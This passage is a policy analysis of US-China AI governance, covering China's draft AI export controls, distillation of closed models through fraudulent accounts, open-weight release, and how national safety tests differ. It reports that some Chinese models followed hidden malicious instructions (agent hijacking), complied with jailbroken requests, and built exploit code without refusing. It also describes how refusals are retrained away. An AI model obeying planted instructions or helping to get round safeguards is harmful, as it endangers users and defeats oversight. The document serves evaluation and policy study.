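Some of the criteria resemble the limits in proposed AI agreements. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a large model's core technology would be restricted if the model used at least 10²⁶ FLOP, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world. Kimi K3 is estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under the first threshold, but it has more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and qualifies only by its ranking, so a FLOP threshold alone would have covered neither model.

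The draft would let Beijing stop a Chinese company from licensing such a model to a foreign firm or installing it on a foreign customer's servers. Companies would also need permission to sell a foreign buyer a complete computing centre with 10,000 or more accelerators. The draft would restrict exports of advanced chip designs, but not of finished chips. It would ban some exports outright, including AI tools that write malicious code and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category of Chinese data. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes an analyst who says this split between prohibited and restricted models matches control to risk.

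The exemptions are wide. In answers to questions published in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry excludes access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, along with anything already public. Open-source releases and Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad would get automatic licences, which the ministry says would take effect almost as soon as a company reports the export.

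Even if the commerce ministry granted licences automatically, it would have a record of the technology that companies sent to overseas Chinese data centres. If Beijing shared these records, Washington could learn something about the sites that run on Ascend chips.

None of these provisions limits what a company may train or run inside China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials discussed a tougher step with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft does not restrict online access.

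Public comment on the draft closed on November 15, but companies have had to register the listed exports since publication. They decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. By October 22, six days after publication, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state-linked account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Six days is hardly enough time to examine a frontier model, so registration looks more like a notice to officials than a safety check.

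Beijing can act without the new list. Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment banned the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. Beijing undid an American company's purchase of a firm no longer based in China, though it took eight months.

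### Where control could fail

No single ministry has all these powers. The NDRC approves imports, the CAC raises security objections and the commerce ministry writes the export list, while provinces handle much of the permitting. In July, after months of delay, officials were still working out how many H200s to allow. Getting the ministries to work together on an AI commitment would probably take an order from the top leadership, whose priorities change. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in Chinese AI policy since 2017, in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically confident and favor growth when they worry about the economy. It found Beijing's next moves unusually hard to predict because confidence was high while the economy was weak.

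Local governments have their own interests in data centres. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. This supported Beijing's policy and brought the provinces investment, which a province would lose if it were ordered to close a data centre. Some local authorities would also be inspecting their own projects. Peng Cheng Lab, which MERICS describes as owned by a provincial government, is building one project in the national computing network with Huawei.

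China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining in the spring of 2021 is a useful precedent because it also required officials to find and switch off computers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining was zero that July and about a fifth by September. Its researchers thought many miners had probably kept working in secret and hidden their locations. Mining machines are easier to scatter than the linked chips of a large training run, so the comparison is most worrying for strict training limits such as 10²⁴ FLOP.

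Smuggled AI chips would be another problem. Beijing has had little reason to look for them, since the smugglers were breaking American rules and supplying Chinese laboratories. Under an agreement, it would need the chips' owners to declare them, which they wouldn't do if they feared punishment. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date might be the easiest solution.

All this concerns what Beijing could do if it wanted to. Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that recent Chinese AI rules give the public little protection and mainly help the industry. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on conversations around China's main AI conference, found that regulators were still concerned mainly with information security and political content, and paid less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. It also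 found that most frontier laboratories treated safety as a matter of compliance.

The commerce ministry did include keeping AI under human control among its stated reasons for the October draft, but the draft's exemptions show how much weight the ministry also gives to exports. To catch dangerous training runs, officials would have to start using their powers for a purpose that has not been their priority.

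### What Washington can make its own companies do

Washington has shown that it can restrict foreign access to an American model at short notice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign entities from using two AI models, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen. Two weeks later the bulletin listed the withdrawal of an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, probably the same measure. Like the Chinese export list, this power covers who may use a model and gives officials no obvious way to stop its training.

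In the US, the main federal commitments on AI safety are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards are due a month later. A company that backed out would face embarrassment and might anger the White House, but the Accord has no legal force.

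Congress could change that. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what a treaty would need, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and place its own evaluators inside companies. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months. None of the bills had become law by early December.

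Presidents can act faster, but their successors can undo what they do. The Biden order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold that now appears in the Chinese draft. President Trump revoked that order. A treaty would last longer, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Congress would probably also have to pass a law to enforce it.

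American companies can sue the government, as Anthropic did after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had done so after the company sought assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Such lawsuits could delay an order to stop a training run by months. They would also protect companies from a government that used safety as a pretext.

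Antitrust law makes it risky for US companies to jointly limit their AI development. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The claim may fail, but lawyers will advise caution while it is pending. A limit imposed by Congress would largely remove this problem, because the companies would be obeying a statute instead of making an agreement among themselves.

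### Enforcing a limit and showing it

Suppose both governments ordered their companies to stop all training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The American order would be public. Companies would challenge it in open court, and publicly traded ones would have to tell investors if it hurt their business. Beijing might instead give its order privately, by telephone.

Almost everything outsiders know about Beijing's H200 restrictions comes from anonymous sources, American testimony and Nvidia's accounts. The NDRC and the industry ministry did not answer Reuters' questions. Outsiders could still tell the restrictions were real because the chips piled up in Hong Kong and the revenue was missing from Nvidia's results. An order to stop a training run on Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia would produce neither kind of evidence.

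Beijing could make its enforcement visible by opening some of its own paperwork. The NDRC knows which companies asked for H200s and why, and provincial officials hold energy reviews for data centres. Foreign inspectors could test such records against sites that they had found for themselves. If the records left out a tenth of the large data centres, the chance of finding at least one omission among 30 randomly chosen sites would be

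1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

The test is weaker for small sites, because inspectors cannot find them by satellite and a cheating government would hide them first. Beijing would also be unlikely to give a rival records that map its computing infrastructure unless Washington gave it similar records in return.

Washington has the opposite problem. Chinese officials can follow American court cases, company filings and press leaks, so they would have a fair chance of noticing an American breach. But they can also see that American law currently gives the president no clear power to stop a training run at home.

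## Do open weights and distillation carry capabilities past controls on chips?

Dangerous capabilities could spread even if both governments held their companies to a training limit, because a developer can acquire a capability without doing all the training behind it. It can download a model whose weights another developer has published, or train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models, and American companies accuse them of distilling American models on a huge scale, so capabilities cross between the two stacks by both routes.

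### Downloading a finished model

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Moonshot launched it on its own service on October 23, 2026 and promised to publish the weights by November 4, as Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At one byte per parameter the file is 3 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could download it in

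(3 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes.

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose main training stage took an estimated 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That computation would take 10,000 H100s about two months, and anyone who downloads the model avoids having to do it.

Running the model still takes hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 3 terabytes of weights need at least 38 H100s, or 19 if each parameter is compressed to half a byte. The MIRI draft treaty would require countries to register a cluster of that size, but the cluster would be too small to detect from satellite images or electricity use.

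### How distillation works

A language model produces text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher model. For one position in a text, a common form of the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

L = α · Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) + (1 − α) · (−log q_y).

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, y is the token that comes next in the training text, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The second term, the cross-entropy, is the ordinary loss for predicting text.

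Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra a 90 percent probability and Sydney 10 percent, while the student gives each 50 percent. The first term is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 and the second is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. With α = 0.5, the value that *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) used in its first training stage, the loss is about 0.53.

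Companies that sell access to a closed model don't reveal enough of these probabilities for that method. Claude's customers get only its text, so an outside developer can use only the second term, with Claude's output as the training text. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this is really training on synthetic data, though most people now call it distillation. Anyone who downloads an open model can read all its probabilities and use the full formula.

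### How much computing distillation saves

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of finishing the same partly trained model, which has 8 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model tried many answers and a program rewarded the correct ones. In distillation, a larger Qwen3 model graded the smaller model's own answers token by token. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours, and the resulting model solved 67.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. Distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4 percent, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The guide attributes the difference to the teacher giving a signal for every token, whereas a reward gives one per answer.

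If the chips did as much useful work as the H100s in earlier estimates, the two methods used

17,920 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP and

1,800 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Distillation used about 90 percent less compute. The MIRI draft would require inspectors' approval from 10²² FLOP, so a reduction of that size could bring such a job below the threshold. But the figures cover only the last stage of training, and leave out the student's earlier training and all the compute Alibaba used to train the teacher. This kind of distillation also needs the teacher's output probabilities, so a laboratory that trains only on Claude's answers cannot expect the same reduction.

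DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, shows how little computing the copying itself can take. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, made up of 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training a student with 32 billion parameters on them takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

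Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered, could do that in a day and a half. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 itself took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much.

| Model | Parameters in use | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
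| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had already been through expensive training, so the factor of 5,000 greatly exaggerates the saving on a whole model. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the computing needed for broad abilities several-fold but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so on these numbers distillation narrows the gap in computing but doesn't close it.

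### What American companies alleged in 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with China. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and said it had found "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around its defences (Bloomberg report in Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also said it had traced some of the activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees (The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the same committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

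Anthropic published numbers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, it counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and just 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. By September the totals were much larger, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sets out:

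| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these developers used "transfer stations", services that resell access from large pools of fake accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude in secret and returned Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests relayed by Moonshot in one ten-day period.

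Also in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six Chinese developers, called distillation the "critical core" of the developers' work and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

Parts of the warning are careless. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The warning also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot exploited, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use.

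The response from China to the distillation charges has mostly been that the practice is common. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that distillation is widely used and that the charges reflect "technological hegemony anxiety" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Three months later, Anthropic alleged that SenseTime had trained on purchased transcripts of Claude's conversations. Beijing has also threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

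Tian is right that the technique is ordinary, but that does not address the specific charge about fake accounts and stolen credentials. Nobody outside Anthropic can check that charge, because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and openly supports export controls.

### How much distillation helped Chinese developers

Outside researchers mostly think distillation helped Chinese labs, but that US agencies exaggerate how much. In February, Lambert put the MiniMax and Moonshot traffic at 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That was enough to improve the later stages of a model's training, since a comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

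The September figures weaken that reassurance. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems, so some of that traffic was not copying, but even a tenth of the total would be a very large dataset.

Lambert's second piece, *How distillation is used today*, from August, gives a reason to expect such data to matter less over time. Copied answers are most useful at the start of reasoning training, or when a developer enters a field where it has no good data. A growing share of a model's performance comes from the long stretch of reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts rather than from another model's answers. Lambert also thinks that Claude Fable 5 appeared too late to have influenced Kimi K3, whereas the US agencies say Moonshot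 extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for it. Neither side has published evidence that would settle this.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing it would not hamper Chinese labs much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects the loss to be a temporary setback, with the worst effects on independent labs that lack the data of companies like Xiaomi or ByteDance.

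Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so restricting chips limits it. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing, and an easier one than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. A rough calculation suggests that the computing gained through distillation is small. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, generating Alibaba's 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens would take 100 to 240 chips three months, or perhaps 2,400 chips if a large model runs ten times more slowly. Huawei ships that many Ascends in a day. Alibaba stood to gain answers better than its own models could write, and limits on chip sales do not stop those answers from crossing a border.

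Stopping the traffic would be hard. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that also serves students, professors and programmers, at prices as much as 70 to 90 percent below the official ones. Sellers forge identity documents or recruit real people in poor countries to pass identity checks. Washington had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

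American companies can do more to protect their own models from distillation. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards and moved on to models it judged less well protected. A company could also keep its best model private, but then it couldn't sell access to it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using an index that combines many tests. Two other estimates cover only cybersecurity, one from Epoch AI in October and one from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares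 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| What the estimate covers | How far open models trail | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
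| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with secret questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The last two rows suggest that general scores overstate the abilities of open models, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The three-month estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore probably at the low end. All these estimates compare open models with publicly available closed models, not with those that laboratories keep in-house.

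The gap in cybersecurity seems to be closing, since AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A few months' delay is also short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty or even pass a law.

### Western models, and Western work on Chinese ones

American and European developers publish weights too. Amazon's Ergo is the strongest American example. Arcee, a small US company, released the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large in January (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*), and France's Mistral has published models since 2023. Epoch AI notes that Meta championed open models in 2024 and then drew back, while Baidu moved toward openness after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed.

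Because the best open models are Chinese, Western developers now build on them. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia, an investment firm with a stake in the industry, notes that using GPT or Claude in the same way would break OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms. If Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic says, Thinking Machines may have legally gained some of Claude's capabilities through Kimi.

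### What open release does to an agreement

A limit on training compute applies only to future training runs. If the United States and China adopted a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, anyone could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which took more than 20 times that much compute to train. Copies are on private computers in many countries, and neither its developer, Moonshot, nor the Chinese government can recall them.

Owners of those copies can also keep training them. The MIRI draft would cap further training on an existing model at 10²³ FLOP, which 16 unregistered H100s could perform in six months. The full Kimi model is too large for 16 H100s, but a distilled model with 32 billion parameters would fit on one. A secret project with few chips would therefore probably start from a small distilled model.

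A treaty could count some of the computing used in distillation. The EU's AI Act, for example, includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data in a model's total, but not the computing used to train the teacher model. Under such a rule, a laboratory could stay under a cap and still gain abilities from a model far above it. The danger is greatest if one party has kept a powerful model from before the agreement, or if a country outside the agreement keeps training new ones. If nobody trains stronger teachers, distillation can only spread abilities that already exist.

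Open weights and distillation spread safeguards less well than abilities. The owner of a downloaded model can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and some models hardly refuse even before retraining. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its successor, GLM 5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to models distilled from Claude. In Anthropic's experiments, distilled models gained dangerous biological and hacking skills even when the conversations used to train them hardly touched on those subjects.

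One government's decision about a release therefore affects the other's security. During Washington's brief June ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting one American model achieves little when open models are so close behind. This is slightly overstated, because a six-month delay gives software companies time to find and fix flaws. Beijing's draft export controls would not lengthen that delay, because they grant open releases automatic licences.

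Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes combining compute thresholds with control over who may query advanced models and checks on cloud customers. Nobody can control who queries an open model that people run on their own machines, so checks on open models would have to come before release. An agreement could require developers to test a model for agreed dangers before they publish it. This would be easier to verify than a training limit. Because publication is public, each government would see the other's breaches without inspectors, satellites or knowledge of which chips the developer had used. Leaks and anonymous uploads would remain a problem, and a government could discover a breach only once it was irreversible.

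Open weights also let each side test the other's models without permission. AISI measured the hacking skills of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A tester who downloads the weights also knows which model is answering. If Moonshot did relay its customers' questions to Claude, anyone who evaluated Kimi through Moonshot's service may have been testing an American model. Chinese researchers have no comparable way to study Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights or sell it in China, but they can download Ergo as freely as Americans can download Kimi.

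## Can a safety test in one country be compared with one in the other?

Anyone can download and test an open model, but two testers can get very different results from the same one. In October 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of how well GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could write working attack code. The model first scored 0.61 points out of 16. After the institute changed three settings in its own testing software, the model scored 8.34, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If the United States and China agreed to require developers to test models before release, they would also have to agree on settings like these, which dangers to test for, and which results should stop a release.

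### What each side asks of developers

Before registering a public chatbot with the CAC, a company must carry out a security assessment, mainly of content. The pass marks come from a technical document, TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 and later turned into a national standard. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and leaks of personal information. Reviewers check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Without that last limit, a company could pass by making its model refuse everything.

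None of these marks measures whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. The same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and followed by a second version a year later, does cover the misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and the possibility that people lose control of AI, but it has no legal force. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and have testers attack their models, but the commitments don't specify a test result that would stop a release.

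The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the Chinese document closest to Western practice. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published it in July 2025. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its release or further development.

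American developers use similar thresholds in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, has "high" and "critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four dangers that developers must always assess.

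| Danger | Chinese registration tests | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | EU code of practice | OpenAI, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of human control | No | Yes | Yes | In part, through self-improvement |
| Large-scale manipulation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Politically forbidden content | Yes | No | No | No |

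The three Chinese and Western frontier frameworks in the table therefore largely agree on which dangers matter, and differ more in legal force. China enforces its content tests but leaves its frontier framework voluntary. Signing the EU code is also voluntary, but any developer that sells in Europe must meet the AI Act's requirements, wherever it is based. Kimi K3's estimated 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the Act's threshold for extra duties. The EU may therefore become the first authority to require the same kind of safety test from Chinese and American laboratories, though no Chinese laboratory was among the code's first signatories in August 2025.

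Chinese developers have also begun to treat hacking ability as a reason for caution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safety controls. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. In October, Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related data and exercises from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It aimed not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

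To keep its promise, Moonshot has to measure where the frontier is. Z.ai's delay also achieved less than it might have, because some of its protections, such as screening users' requests and monitoring the model's work, have no effect once someone runs the weights on their own machine.

### What makes two tests comparable

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published the most detailed government tests of Chinese models. Its reports describe the test conditions in enough detail to show how much they can vary. Most of the examples below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

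| Condition | How a difference can mislead |
| --- | --- |
| Threat | CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions, and in how much detail. A test of whether the answers are correct could rank the same models differently. |
| Tasks | Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. On a secret programming test of its own, CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. |
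| Language | A model may refuse a request in English and answer it in another language. |
| Effort | Without a prompt supplied by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. |
| Tools | CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an agent in Inspect, a British testing program. Z.ai tested its successor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. |
| Safeguards | CAISI measured American models' abilities with their outer filters switched off, and their refusals with the filters on. |
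| Pass mark | Two testers can get the same score and disagree about whether it is dangerous. |

Effort includes the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 20 percent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 20 percent over many such tasks. A tester who allows three attempts and keeps the best will record

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent.

Neither tester has made a mistake, but someone comparing their reports could conclude that the model had become more than twice as capable.

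The Japanese test shows what can go wrong in the software that surrounds a model. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to submit attack code to a grading tool, which runs the code and records what it achieved. In the first round, GLM-5.3 never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so most of its work was never graded. After the testers changed how their software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it and switched its reasoning mode on, calls to the grading tool rose from 19 to 181. Because they made the changes at the same time, they don't know which one mattered most.

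A broken test can easily make a model look safe. Here the testers had a reason to look for a fault, since GLM-5.3 had scored lower than its predecessor and others had reported strong results. A government that wanted to approve a model would have less reason to look. To guard against this problem, CAISI first reproduces some of the developer's published scores on ordinary knowledge tests to check that the model is running properly.

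### One model, two verdicts

GLM-5.2 can pass or fail a safeguards test depending on how the tester asks for help with hacking. An American and a Chinese regulator could therefore get different results for the same model, even if both required it to refuse most such requests.

Suppose the Chinese regulator uses single questions with an openly malicious purpose, much as China's registration tests do. CAISI has 30 such questions, on topics like sabotage and building attack code. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even after CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It would therefore pass.

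In the US, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 10 ExploitBench tasks. For each task, it gave the model software with a known flaw, told it to build the strongest attack it could, and allowed up to 300 messages. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, so it would fail a safety test that required refusal.

Both results are correct. The questions in the Chinese regulator's test state a criminal purpose, while the ExploitBench tasks look like routine security engineering. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse based more on the stated purpose than on the activity. An attacker would leave out the purpose, so ExploitBench is a better guide to how the model would respond to one. The regulator's test is still useful for finding models that help even people who state a criminal purpose.

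Neither result shows the model's ability. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent of the available points in ExploitBench, compared with 38.1 percent for Opus 4.8 and 57.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. A regulator concerned about ability could pass GLM-5.2 on those figures, because it often failed even though it never refused. Ability is the better thing to regulate in open models, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

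### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks covering safety, engineering, science and mathematics, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

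The security results were further apart. DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. CAISI calls this agent hijacking. When jailbroken, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. GovConExec reported that CAISI also found DeepSeek repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

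To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of success. If one model has even odds on a task, a model 400 points weaker has odds of 1 to 10, or about a 9 percent chance of succeeding.

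In April 2026 CAISI used this method to estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro and other leading Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones (CAISI). That is much longer than the 93 days Raschka calculated for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. The estimates cover different models, and CAISI also uses secret tests, on which open models tend to trail by more.

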